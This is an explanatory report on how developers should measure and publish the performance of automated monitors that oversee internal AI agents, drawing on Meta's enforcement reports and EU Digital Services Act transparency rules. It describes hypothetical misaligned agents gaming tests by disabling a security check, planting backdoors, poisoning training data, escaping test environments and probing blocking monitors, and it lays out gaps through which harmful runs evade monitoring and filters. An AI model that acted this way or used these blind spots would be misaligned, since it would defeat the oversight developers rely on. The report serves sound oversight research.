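# Reporting standards for automated monitors that oversee AI agents

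## What automated monitors do and what a report on them must measure

An automated monitor is a system, usually an AI model, that reviews an AI agent's actions, such as running code or searching the web, and flags anything that looks harmful so that a person can check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that pursue goals, often ones that a user sets in ordinary language, with tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser.

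AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, use many agents internally to write code, run experiments and help train later models. People worry about the access this work requires. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that internal agents may work under fewer restrictions than the products customers use. They may also be able to reach model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safety tests and production code, and to launch training runs. An agent with goals its developer did not intend could use this access to plant a backdoor in code or poison the data for a future model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) examines both possibilities and four others, including undermining safety research and setting up an unauthorised deployment.

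Monitoring is a form of AI control, a set of safeguards meant to work even if the agent acts against its developer. Developers train agents to behave well and add these safeguards in case the training has failed. Anthropic divides its own risk assessment in a similar way, first estimating how likely a model is to attempt something harmful, then how likely the attempt is to succeed despite the safeguards.

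People can read only a small fraction of what the agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the two companies' disclosures that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches human safety review. Monitors read nearly all the rest, and outsiders know about the monitors mainly through figures that the developer chooses to publish.

### One run through the pipeline

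A run is one task or session that an agent carries out, and a transcript is the written record of a run. In a hypothetical run, an engineer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent gets the test to pass by switching off a security check and doesn't turn the check back on.

Detecting a dangerous run depends first on coverage, the share of agent activity that a monitor reads. Strong monitors are expensive to run on everything, so developers often apply cheap ones broadly and reserve the strong ones for activity they consider risky. Charnock and colleagues list several ways a dangerous run can go undetected at this stage. The developer may have exempted that kind of activity from monitoring, the rules that assign runs to monitors may send it to a weak one, or the transcript may lack the step that mattered.

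A coverage figure means little unless the report says what it is a percentage of. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a 25% sample of the exchanges in which agents in the most common set-ups take actions. Each exchange comes with the conversation that led up to it, and most runs include many actions, so the monitor sees at least part of far more than 25% of runs. If a run has ten such exchanges, sampled independently, the chance that the monitor reads at least one is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A developer could truthfully report coverage of 25% of exchanges or 94% of runs of this length, but the higher figure slightly overstates coverage because actions late in a run may come after the last sampled exchange.

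A monitor that reads a run may flag it, meaning that it classifies the run as suspicious before any human has looked. Many monitors produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a run counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful runs but also wrongly flags more harmless ones. The catch rate also depends on what information the monitor has. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that access to the agent's reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%.

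A flagged run may never reach a human reviewer, because further automated filters remove familiar kinds of false alarm and summarise what is left. In Anthropic's pipeline of April 2026, one such stage removed 95% of a monitor's flags. If a filter mistakes the disabled security check for routine maintenance, no human reviews the run, but the developer can still correctly report that its monitor flagged it. A central complaint in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is that a catch rate measured at the first flag does not account for problem runs that later filters discard.

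In human review, a person reads the flagged run and either dismisses it or escalates it, which means deciding that it needs a response and passing it on. An override is a human decision that reverses the monitor's, either by dismissing a run it flagged or by finding harm in a run it let pass.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that people dismissed some correct automated warnings as false positives, so flawed material stayed in use longer than it should have. Those warnings were about training environments, the artificial tasks on which models practise, rather than agent runs. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the people who review monitors' warnings catch harmful behaviour in agent runs.

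The end-to-end catch rate is the share of all harmful runs that end in a human escalation. It is the product of the rates at each stage, provided that each rate is measured only on the harmful runs that reached that stage. Suppose that monitors read 90% of harmful runs and flag 80% of those, that filters keep 75% of the correct flags, and that reviewers escalate 90% of the harmful runs they read. The end-to-end catch rate is then 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 49%. More than half of the harmful runs go without a response, even though every stage has a rate of at least 75%.

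A monitor's speed is separate from its catch rate. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into three lags: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. The last can be much longer than the others. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the flag came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that.

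### Reading afterwards and blocking first

Much of the monitoring of internal agents happens offline, meaning the monitor reads an action after it has run. A blocking monitor checks the action before it runs. Anthropic built one in August 2026 for environments where it tests its models. When this classifier detects an attempt to break out of the environment, it blocks the tool call (the agent's instruction to an outside program), ends the task and alerts a human.

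Only blocking helps when an action cannot be undone. But a false alarm from a blocking monitor halts legitimate work immediately, while one from an offline monitor only takes up a reviewer's time. The blocking monitors in use generally stop single actions, as Pistillo and colleagues observe, and the agent can keep looking for a way around them at machine speed. Stricter blocking would cut off those attempts but would probably slow the agents' ordinary work.

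The argument for reading afterwards is that the developer can reverse some damage and benefits from learning that an agent is misbehaving at all. Anthropic adds an argument from probability. Suppose a misaligned agent has *n* good opportunities to do harm and acts on each one independently with probability *p*. The chance of exactly one attack is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is greatest when *p* = 1/*n*. That maximum is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as *n* grows, so the agent is more likely to attack never or at least twice than exactly once. A monitor that catches an early attempt gives the developer a chance to prevent later ones.

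This is more reassuring for some attacks than for others. Anthropic itself makes an exception for a first attack that changes the model's weights or instructions to discourage further attacks, because no second attempt then follows. It is also optimistic to assume that the monitor's chances of missing each attempt are independent. If the monitor tends to miss some kind of attack, it will probably miss the second attempt for the same reason it missed the first.

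It makes sense to report blocking and offline monitors separately, because a blocking monitor with an 80% catch rate prevented 80% of the harmful actions, while an offline monitor with the same rate detected 80% of them after they had happened.

### The measures of error

A monitor can err by flagging a harmless run or by missing a harmful one. Five measures describe how often it is right or wrong, and they differ mainly in their denominators. The table gives their values for 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful, assuming for simplicity that the monitor reads every run. The third column describes a monitor that flags 80% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones. The last column describes a monitor that never flags anything.

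| Measure | Definition | Working monitor | Monitor that flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Harmful runs as a share of all runs | 100 of 1,000,000 = 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Recall (catch rate) | Flagged harmful runs as a share of all harmful runs | 80 of 100 = 80% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | Flagged harmless runs as a share of all harmless runs | 9,999 of 999,900 = 1% | 0% |
| Precision | Harmful runs as a share of all flagged runs | 80 of 10,079 = about 0.8% | Undefined, as there are no flags |
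| Accuracy | Correct judgements as a share of all runs | 989,981 of 1,000,000 = about 99.0% | 999,900 of 1,000,000 = 99.99% |

The monitor that flags nothing has the higher accuracy because harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. At that ratio, accuracy depends almost entirely on how rarely a monitor flags harmless runs. A developer that published only an accuracy of 99% would tell readers almost nothing about whether its monitor catches harm.

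Precision determines how many flagged runs reviewers must read to find each harmful one, which is about 126 in the example. If they read roughly 50 runs a week, as Anthropic's researchers do by hand, the 10,079 flagged runs would take almost four years. Developers therefore put filters between the monitor and the reviewers, even though the filters may remove real cases.

Low precision does not by itself mean that the monitor is bad. Precision depends on the base rate *b* as well as on recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f*:

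precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the example, raising recall from 80% to 100% would raise precision only from 0.8% to 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 7.4%. But precision would also rise to about 7.4% if the monitor were unchanged and the agents misbehaved ten times as often, so someone who saw only the higher precision could not tell whether the monitor had improved or the agents had misbehaved more.

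Some of these measures are harder to obtain than others. To estimate precision, the developer can have people read a sample of the flagged runs and judge which were harmful. When harm is this rare, nearly every flag is false, so the share of all runs flagged closely approximates the false-positive rate. The monitor in the example flags 1.008% of all runs and has a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic's tables of monitor performance include the share of internal traffic flagged, with a note that lower is better, which makes sense for the same reason.

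Recall is difficult to measure because it requires knowing how many harmful runs the monitor missed. In the example, 20 of the 989,921 unflagged runs are harmful, or about one in 49,500. A person who read 1,000 unflagged runs at random would have roughly a 2% chance of finding even one, so most such checks would wrongly suggest that the monitor misses nothing. Developers therefore test monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain the kind of harm that the monitor should catch, and count how many it flags. This count is exact for the test set, but, as GovAI stresses, it applies to real use only to the extent that the synthetic attacks resemble what a misaligned agent would do. Nobody has a large collection of real cases to compare them with.

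### Counts and judgements

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy distinguishes operational metrics from evaluation metrics, which reports on automated systems tend to mix. Operational metrics count what a system did. For a monitor, these would be the runs it read, the flags it raised, the flags that people reviewed and the cases they escalated. Evaluation metrics, such as precision and recall, also require a separate human judgement of whether the system was right under a stated set of rules. Davy was writing about online platforms and the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires them to publish figures on their moderation, but the distinction applies unchanged to agent monitors.

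Counts are easy to collect, since the system produces them as it runs, but they are also easy to read too much into. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor raised twice as many flags this quarter as last. The agents may have behaved worse, the monitor may have become better at spotting harm, someone may have lowered the threshold and doubled the false alarms, or there may have been twice as many runs. Dividing by the number of runs accounts for only the last explanation. Davy compares the problem to the "dark figure" in crime statistics, the unreported crimes that official counts omit. Criminologists have to estimate that figure from surveys of victims. A company that holds a record of everything on its own system is better placed, because it can draw a sample and have people judge it.

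A useful report needs both counts and judgements at every stage of the pipeline. Charnock and colleagues group what an outside assessor should examine under coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review. Their "accuracy" includes both missed harm and false alarms, so it requires more than the single percentage in the table. Coverage is mostly counting, but someone still has to judge whether the unread part includes agents with access to model weights or production systems. At the review stage, a developer can count the runs that people read, but to judge whether they dismissed the right ones it has to check their decisions a second time.

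Online platforms have produced reports of this sort for years, first voluntarily and then under law, and these reports are a useful precedent. The platforms' automated systems judge enormous volumes of posts against their rules, human moderators see a small part of them, and the company that runs the system also writes the report on it. One limit of the parallel is that a user whose post is removed can complain, while nobody may know there is anything to complain about when a monitor misses a harmful run. But outsiders are in much the same position in both cases. Davy, a former data scientist on a platform's trust and safety team, reports that such companies use evaluation metrics to make their own decisions but rarely include them in their transparency reports, which periodically give figures on moderation.

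## Facebook's enforcement reports: counts and appeals in place of error rates

By May 2019 Facebook had published three editions of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, a voluntary set of figures on how it enforces its rules for users' posts. The company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, still publishes the report, now twice a year. For each policy area, such as hate speech or nudity, it gives up to five figures:

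- Content actioned is the number of posts or accounts that the company acted against for breaking a rule, whether by removing a post, covering it with a warning screen or disabling an account.
- The proactive rate is the share of that content that the company found before any user reported it.
- Prevalence is the estimated share of all content views that went to rule-breaking content.
- Appealed content is the amount of actioned content whose removal or restriction users contested.
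- Restored content is the amount that the company later put back, either after an appeal or, as Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* notes, because it found the problem itself.

All of these are operational metrics except prevalence, which requires reviewers to separately label a sample of viewed posts. The reports gave neither precision nor recall until December 2025, when Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

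The count of content actioned depends heavily on what people post. Facebook disabled 1.2 billion fake accounts in the last quarter of 2018 and 2.19 billion in the next quarter. *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) attributes the increase to automated attacks that created accounts in bulk. The increase of more than 80% does not show whether detection had become better or worse.

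### The share found before a user report

Readers have often mistaken the proactive rate for a catch rate. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines it as follows:

proactive rate = content found and actioned before a user reported it / all content actioned

Recall would be the share of all rule-breaking content that Facebook's systems find. The proactive rate leaves out rule-breaking posts that nobody finds, as Meta's page acknowledges. Kissane, in *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, gives an example in which Facebook removes 100 of 2,000 hateful posts. Its systems find 95 of the 100 and users report the other five, so the proactive rate is 95%. But 1,900 posts stay up, and the systems' recall is only 4.75%.

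Kissane chose those numbers to match Facebook's own internal estimates. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied tens of thousands of internal documents, and her lawyers used them in complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes one document that estimated Facebook deleted less than 5% of the hate speech posted to it and called even that figure optimistic. Another estimated that Facebook acted on about 2%. In a longer extract that Kissane reproduces, employees wrote that more rigorous estimates were closer to 3%, and that the figure for violence and incitement was around 0.6%.

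It isn't clear what these percentages are shares of. The extracts refer to hate speech posted or present on the platform, while Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, describes the same estimates as shares of the views that hate speech received. The two could differ a lot, since a few popular posts can draw much of the audience. Kissane also cautions that the public has seen only excerpts, which the whistleblower's side selected because they contradicted the company's statements. Still, the catch rate was in the low single digits on either reading. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) gives a proactive rate for hate speech of over 97% in October 2021.

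Part of the gap comes from the threshold for automatic removal. According to one leaked memo, training a classifier to delete posts at 95% precision will never make much difference. Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, defends a high threshold, arguing that a lower one would remove posts by people describing or condemning hate speech. When a classification was less certain, Facebook could show the post to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. That policy is reasonable, but the proactive rate doesn't measure how many posts it misses.

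The proactive rate can even rise when enforcement gets worse. Suppose that in Kissane's example the company spends less time on user complaints, so they lead to two removals instead of five. The proactive rate rises from 95% to about 98% (95 of 97), while the share of hateful posts removed falls from 5% to 4.85%. Something like this seems to have happened. The Journal reported that Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, and that this inflated the apparent success of its AI in the public statistics.

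Even Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, blurred the distinction in his April 2018 testimony to Congress, which Kissane quotes. He told senators that, of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content Facebook took down, its systems flagged 99% before any person saw it. The next day he told a House committee that the systems could take down 99% of such content "in our system", which is a claim about recall. Kissane also lists several news outlets that made the same mistake in 2020. An AI developer would invite the same mistake by reporting that its monitor was the first to flag 97% of known incidents, because that total excludes incidents nobody discovered.

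Rosen agreed that the proactive rate doesn't show what Facebook misses. He argued that outsiders should judge the company by prevalence, which for hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05% of views. Prevalence includes missed content, and it also reflects the effect of showing posts that might be hate speech to fewer people, which the leaked removal figures leave out.

But prevalence can't be used in place of recall either, because it also depends on how much hate speech people post. If Facebook's removals prevented 5% of the views that hate speech would otherwise have received, prevalence without them would have been about 0.053%. If they prevented 90%, it would have been about 0.5%. The published 0.05% is consistent with both. The problem is more serious for agent monitors, because harmful runs are probably very rare. In the earlier example of 100 harmful runs in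 a million, even a monitor that flagged nothing would miss harm in only 0.01% of all runs.

### The expert group and the problem of ambiguous cases

In 2018 Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group to assess whether its published metrics were accurate and meaningful. Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019) lists the group's seven members, who were academics in fields such as law, criminology and political science. Facebook paid them a fixed fee before they began, so the payment did not depend on their conclusions. They received confidential information about the company's methods and could question its engineers. According to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), they did not see user data or audit the data behind the metrics.

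The group found the published metrics reasonable and compared them to official crime statistics. It also judged that Facebook's audit of the accuracy of its own content review was well designed, provided that Facebook carried it out as described (Plumb, 2019, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*).

The first of the group's 15 recommendations was to publish accuracy rates. As Davy recounts, the experts wanted precision, recall and similar measures for both human and automated decisions. They also wanted Facebook to publish how often it reversed decisions on appeal, but warned against making reversals the only public measure of accuracy. In its third report, Facebook added figures on appeals and on restored content but withheld the accuracy rates. For the next six years, reversals were outsiders' main regular evidence on accuracy.

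Facebook's reason was that reasonable people can disagree about whether an ambiguous post breaks a rule, which makes it hard to say whether a reviewer labelled it accurately. The company said it was trying to make its policies clearer and looking for a measure of accuracy that ambiguous posts would not distort.

This difficulty applies equally to prevalence, the metric Facebook considered most important. To estimate prevalence, reviewers label sampled posts as violating or not. Some posts are ambiguous, and changes in how reviewers label can noticeably change the estimate. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because of changes to reviewers' training and workflows. Meta published the new figure with that explanation, and it could have done the same with precision in 2019.

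Facebook also had some idea of its error rate at the time. Zuckerberg wrote in a November 2018 note (copy released by the Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020) that review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. He said that most mistakes came from misapplying the nuances of the policies, and few from disagreement about what the policies should be. This doesn't quite answer the objection, since careful reviewers are most likely to disagree about the nuances. Still, Facebook published this rough figure six months before it explained why accuracy was so hard to define.

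A company can also report how often its reviewers disagree. Suppose that reviewers check 1,000 removals and find 850 clearly right, 50 clearly wrong and 100 on which they disagree. Precision is then between 85% and 95%, depending on how the disputed cases are counted, and the width of that range indicates how clear the rules are. Meta's current method gives less information because every disputed post ends up counted as right or wrong. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may label a sampled post, with a third deciding if they disagree. Meta's 95% confidence range covers uncertainty from sampling, not disagreement between reviewers. People who review agent runs will face similar disputes, for example over whether an agent that switched off a security check took a permitted shortcut.

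Facebook had a stronger objection to measuring recall. The group also recommended reporting actioned content as a proportion of all violating content, which is close to recall. To do this, the company would need to know how many violating posts exist, but it had only a sample of views. The two sides discussed the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which corrects for unequal chances of selection by weighting each sampled item by the inverse of its chance. A post with one view would then count a million times as much as a post with a million views, so a few obscure posts in the sample could greatly change the estimate. Posts that nobody viewed would never enter the sample, and the company would miss many of the posts it removed early unless it sampled continuously.

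The group agreed that these were serious limits. Facebook concluded that it would need a new labelling effort and did not make it a priority. AI developers are in a better position because they can keep a transcript of every run and sample runs directly. Their main difficulty is that few sampled runs will contain any harm.

### What appeals can and cannot reveal

Davy shows how much an outsider can learn from the published figures. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. The count alone could not explain the rise, and the same would be true if a monitor's flags doubled. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025) attributes a fall in the prevalence of nudity to adjustments to its detection technology. This suggests that changes in detection caused at least part of the rise in actions, but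 more aggressive detection could have caught more violations, more innocent posts or both.

Davy therefore looked at the appeals. The total number stayed level, while the number that succeeded more than doubled. He concluded that wrongful removals had probably risen somewhat, but that nobody outside Meta could tell what share of removals were wrong.

The figures support two readings. Successful appeals more than doubled as a share of all appeals, which suggests that accuracy fell sharply. But removals also roughly doubled, so successful appeals rose much less as a share of removals, which suggests that Meta was removing more content with similar accuracy. Choosing between them requires knowing how likely people were to appeal in each quarter, both when Meta was right and when it was wrong.

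In May 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. December fell within the quarter that Davy examined, but the estimate combines all policies and excludes large-scale spam, so the precision of the nudity removals remains unknown.

Appeals can't supply the missing error rate. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly, so its error rate is 10%. Users appeal 20% of the wrongful removals and 2% of the correct ones, which makes 2,000 and 1,800 appeals. If the platform decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 2,000 removals, which is about 53% of the 3,800 appeals and 2% of all removals. A critic could cite the first percentage and the platform the second, though neither is close to the true error rate.

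In symbols, let *e* be the true error rate, *w* the share of wrongly removed posts whose authors appeal, and *c* the same share for correctly removed posts. Then:

reversals as a share of removals = *ew*

reversals as a share of appeals = *ew* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*c*)

Facebook publishes enough to calculate the left-hand sides of the two equations, but the equations contain three unknowns. Very different error rates can therefore produce the same published figures, as the table shows for 100,000 removals.

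| True error rate | Wrongly removed posts appealed | Correctly removed posts appealed | Total appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 50% of 4,000 | 1.875% of 96,000 | 3,800 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 20% of 10,000 | 2% of 90,000 | 3,800 | 2,000 |
| 20% | 10% of 20,000 | 2.25% of 80,000 | 3,800 | 2,000 |

If the platform decides appeals correctly, the reversals mean that at least 2% of these removals were wrong. To estimate the full error rate, someone has to check a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed.

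The share of people who appeal also depends on what the platform allows. When the COVID-19 pandemic reduced Facebook's review capacity in early 2020, the company could not always offer appeals, although people could still register their disagreement. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* says the company left these disagreements out of its appeal figures until 2022. A drop in appeals during those years could therefore have resulted from the shortage of reviewers, even if the number of mistakes had not changed.

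Something similar could happen with a blocking monitor for AI agents. If the monitor wrongly stops an engineer's agent, the engineer may complain, but may also just reword the task and try again. If the developer estimated false alarms from complaints, the estimate would fall whenever engineers decided that complaining wasn't worth the effort.

### A report that left out part of its subject

Facebook's proactive rate and appeal figures can mislead even when the underlying counts are complete, and in Germany the company was fined over an incomplete count. From January 2018, the Network Enforcement Act required Facebook to report twice a year on how it handled complaints about illegal content (Drabiniok, 2019, *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*). The Federal Office of Justice imposed the €2 million fine in July 2019 over the company's report for the first half of 2018. CMS Law-Now's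 *Facebook fined EUR 2 m for infringement of Germany's Network Enforcement Act* (2019) describes the penalty as the first under the act.

Facebook had two complaint channels but counted only the complaints made through the one it had set up for the new law, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019). The regulator also found that the report gave incomplete information about the reviewers' language skills, according to *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019). DW's *Germany fines Facebook over hate speech complaints* (2019) reports that Facebook said the law was unclear and that it might appeal.

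The published number may well have been correct for the channel it covered, but readers would take it for the total and couldn't tell from the number alone that it was partial. A developer could make the same omission by reporting every flag on its coding agents but leaving out agents that run on a separate research system. Readers could spot the gap only if the report listed every system on which agents run, including those that no monitor covers.

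Facebook's voluntary reports had similar gaps, but no regulator could fine the company for them. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Digital Services Act Truly a Transparency Machine* notes that the enforcement report covered 11 policy areas, while the Community Standards contained 24 rules. In November 2019 Facebook (2019) also corrected figures for content actioned, the proactive rate, appeals and restored content going back to the third quarter of 2018, after finding a discrepancy in its accounting and changing some of its methods. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) records that accountants judged the figures for the last quarter of 2021 to be fairly stated, but they checked them against Meta's own criteria, which did not include precision or recall.

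### From voluntary figures to European law

Davy argues that the European Union's Digital Services Act largely adopted the metrics that Facebook, Google and other companies had already chosen. His main evidence is the European Commission's public consultation of June to September 2020, in which the Commission asked companies with voluntary transparency reports which metrics they included. The answer options closely resemble the metrics the act eventually required. Some companies, including Facebook, suggested other ways of choosing metrics, but Davy finds little sign that the consultation or the later negotiations changed much.

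The drafters might have chosen similar metrics without copying the list, since removals and complaints are obvious things for a regulator to count. Davy's broader criticism, that they should have decided what the public needed to know before choosing metrics, is more persuasive. Facebook's own experts had asked for precision and recall a year before the consultation opened.

The choice is also hard to undo, because the act specifies the metrics in its text. Data scientists expect to revise a metric as they discover its flaws, but revising these metrics could require new legislation. A later implementing act standardised the format of the reports but did not change the definitions. If lawmakers regulate agent monitors the same way, the figures AI developers happen to publish now could become the legal standard.

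Davy identifies one exception among the required metrics, the "indicators of accuracy" that Article 15 of the act obliges platforms to publish for their automated moderation. He considers the ones they had published so far essentially meaningless.

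## The European Union's common template: published accuracy, precision and recall

Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act requires companies that moderate their users' content by automated means to describe the system, its precise purposes and its safeguards. They must also publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means" (quoted in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, 2026). Small firms are exempt, and most others report once a year. Very large online platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union, report at least every six months. Article 42(2)(c) requires these platforms to break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the member states, so that readers can see whether a classifier that works well in English works badly in Maltese.

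Neither article defines an indicator of accuracy. The very large platforms had to publish their first reports in November 2023, and each chose its own indicator.

### Each platform's own measure

TikTok defined its error rate as the proportion of videos and ads that it reinstated after an appeal, according to the comparison of early reports in Tech Policy Press. It counted all other removals as accurate, including wrongful ones that nobody appealed. X gave "overturn rates" for all suspensions, which combined the mistakes of its automated systems with those of its staff. Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat described their systems in words and gave no comparable figures.

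Google used a different measure for almost every service. The table lists the main measures from Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of 2025, the last period before a common template applied.

| Service | What Google measured | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ads | Fully automated decisions overturned after human review | 0.17% |
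| Search | Typical precision of its detection of web spam | About 99% |
| Maps | Automated decisions that human evaluators judged correct | 88% |
| Play | Automated actions against apps reversed on appeal | Under 1% |
| Shopping | Moderation actions overturned | Under 0.05% |
| YouTube | Views that went to rule-breaking videos, April to June | 0.14–0.15% |

These figures can't be used to rank the services by the quality of their moderation. The Shopping figure looks excellent, but Google reversed its decision in 71% of the Shopping appeals it had finished reviewing. The YouTube figure, like Facebook's, is a prevalence estimate. Google argues that it is a good guide to the automated systems because they are the first to detect most violations, but the estimate also depends on what people upload and watch.

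Only the Maps figure estimates how often the system was wrong about content in general. Google drew a random sample of all user contributions, had people judge them, and counted how often the automated decision was right. It reported a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%, about what a simple random sample of 130 contributions would give. Accuracy by language ranged from 72% for Maltese to 94% for Greek and Norwegian. Samples of that size are too small to distinguish most of the languages, but Maltese and Greek do differ, since the interval for Maltese ends at 79% and the one for Greek begins at 88%. The method's weakness is that it measures only accuracy, which does not separate wrongful removals from misses.

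### What the 2024 regulation asks for

After the first round of reports, Miller (2023) suggested in *First Transparency Reports Under Digital Services Act Are Difficult to Compare* that a public template would remove some of the differences between them. After two years of reports, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) found that many platforms still did not clearly explain how they calculated their statistics.

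*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template. Companies had to collect data for it from 1 July 2025, and the very large platforms' first reports under it covered the second half of that year. Companies have two months after each reporting period to publish. The quantitative part of the template is a machine-readable spreadsheet, and the qualitative part consists of free-text fields of at most 5,000 characters each. A report that omits any part without a specific and objective reason counts as incomplete.

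Under one of the more careful instructions, a company must enter 0 where something could have happened but did not, and leave the row blank where it could not have happened. For example, a platform that has no power to suspend payments to users leaves that row blank, while one that has the power but never used it enters 0. A report on agent monitors needs the same distinction, because "no flags" could mean either that a monitor read the system and flagged nothing or that no monitor read it.

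The instructions for the accuracy indicators are much looser. The spreadsheet has rows for accuracy, precision and recall, which companies must report "for automatically removed content". They must use separate rows for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier, and may add rows for images, video, audio and text. They must also explain each indicator and justify choosing it in a context column. The row for accuracy has a sentence of explanation, but the rows for precision and recall have none.

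The formulas for precision and recall are standard, so the missing definitions matter less than the regulation's failure to settle which items to count. Its one phrase on the subject, "for automatically removed content", makes the problem worse because the system flagged every item in that set. Within the set, accuracy therefore equals precision, and recall is always 100% because there are no misses. To report a meaningful recall figure, a platform must include content that its system did not remove, and it must decide for itself which content to include.

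The free-text part is for the "input criteria" behind the indicators and the method of calculating them. Companies are encouraged to describe how error rates vary between groups, and they may add information on the accuracy of human reviewers. There are also six suggested measures besides precision and recall, including the false-positive rate and the miss rate. A platform could use this field to explain its test set fully, but it could also fill it with a vague paragraph, and software can't compare free text across platforms.

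The template also requires a measure of prevalence, meaning users' exposure to violating content, such as that content's share of all views. This measure goes in a free-text field, separate from the accuracy indicators.

The rules on corrections are the part most worth copying. A company that finds an error or changes a method may publish an updated report, but it must mark the new version, highlight the changes, give the reasons and the date, and explain how it made the correction. Every version must stay public for five years. Google's last report before the template shows the older practice. It disclosed in a footnote that an error had caused the previous report to give 0 notices about child sexual abuse material on Maps when the true number was 107. Someone who read only the earlier report would have no reason to doubt the zero. Under the new rules, Snap published its *European Union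 DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on 1 April 2026, and the report's page still lists Version 1.0 of 27 February.

### The first figures under the template

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the European Union for the second half of 2025. The platforms gave the following overall figures for their automated moderation. YouTube reported on ads separately.

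| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% |
| YouTube | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.70% | 96.27% | 99.96% |

Platforms had declined for years to publish recall, so the last column is an advance. Its figures also differ the most. Taken at face value, they would mean that X's systems catch nearly every violation, Facebook's about half, and YouTube's almost none outside advertising.

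Several platforms did not fully break down their figures by language. Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, but X covered only seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown by language or country. Country figures are a poor substitute for language figures. Belgium has three official languages, and a figure for Germany may not hold for posts in German from Austria.

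Snap used countries as a proxy for language, explaining that it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Pinterest gave no breakdown by language because its content is visual. The regulation excludes a violation from the language figures if it lies only in the image, and a company in that position could have said so in the column for context. Trujillo and colleagues recommend letting platforms depart from the template under stated conditions, which seems better than forcing them to either leave the figures blank or report them in the wrong unit.

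The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) welcomed the first round of reports and gave as an example that anyone can now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms in areas such as scams. Error rates are harder to compare, and simple arithmetic on the published figures shows why.

### The share of violations that each row implies

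If a platform calculated accuracy, precision and recall on the same set of test items, a reader can use the three figures to calculate what share of those items broke the rules. Trujillo and colleagues do not calculate this share, but their table and the definitions of the three measures are enough to do so.

Let *b* be the share of test items that break the rules (the base rate), *A* the accuracy, *p* the precision and *r* the recall. As shares of all the items:

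- correct flags are *rb*
- misses are (1 − *r*)*b*
- false alarms are *rb*(1/*p* − 1), because correct flags make up a share *p* of all flags

The misses and false alarms together are all the errors, or 1 − *A*. Adding them and solving for *b* gives:

*b* = (1 − *A*) / (1 + *r*/*p* − 2*r*)

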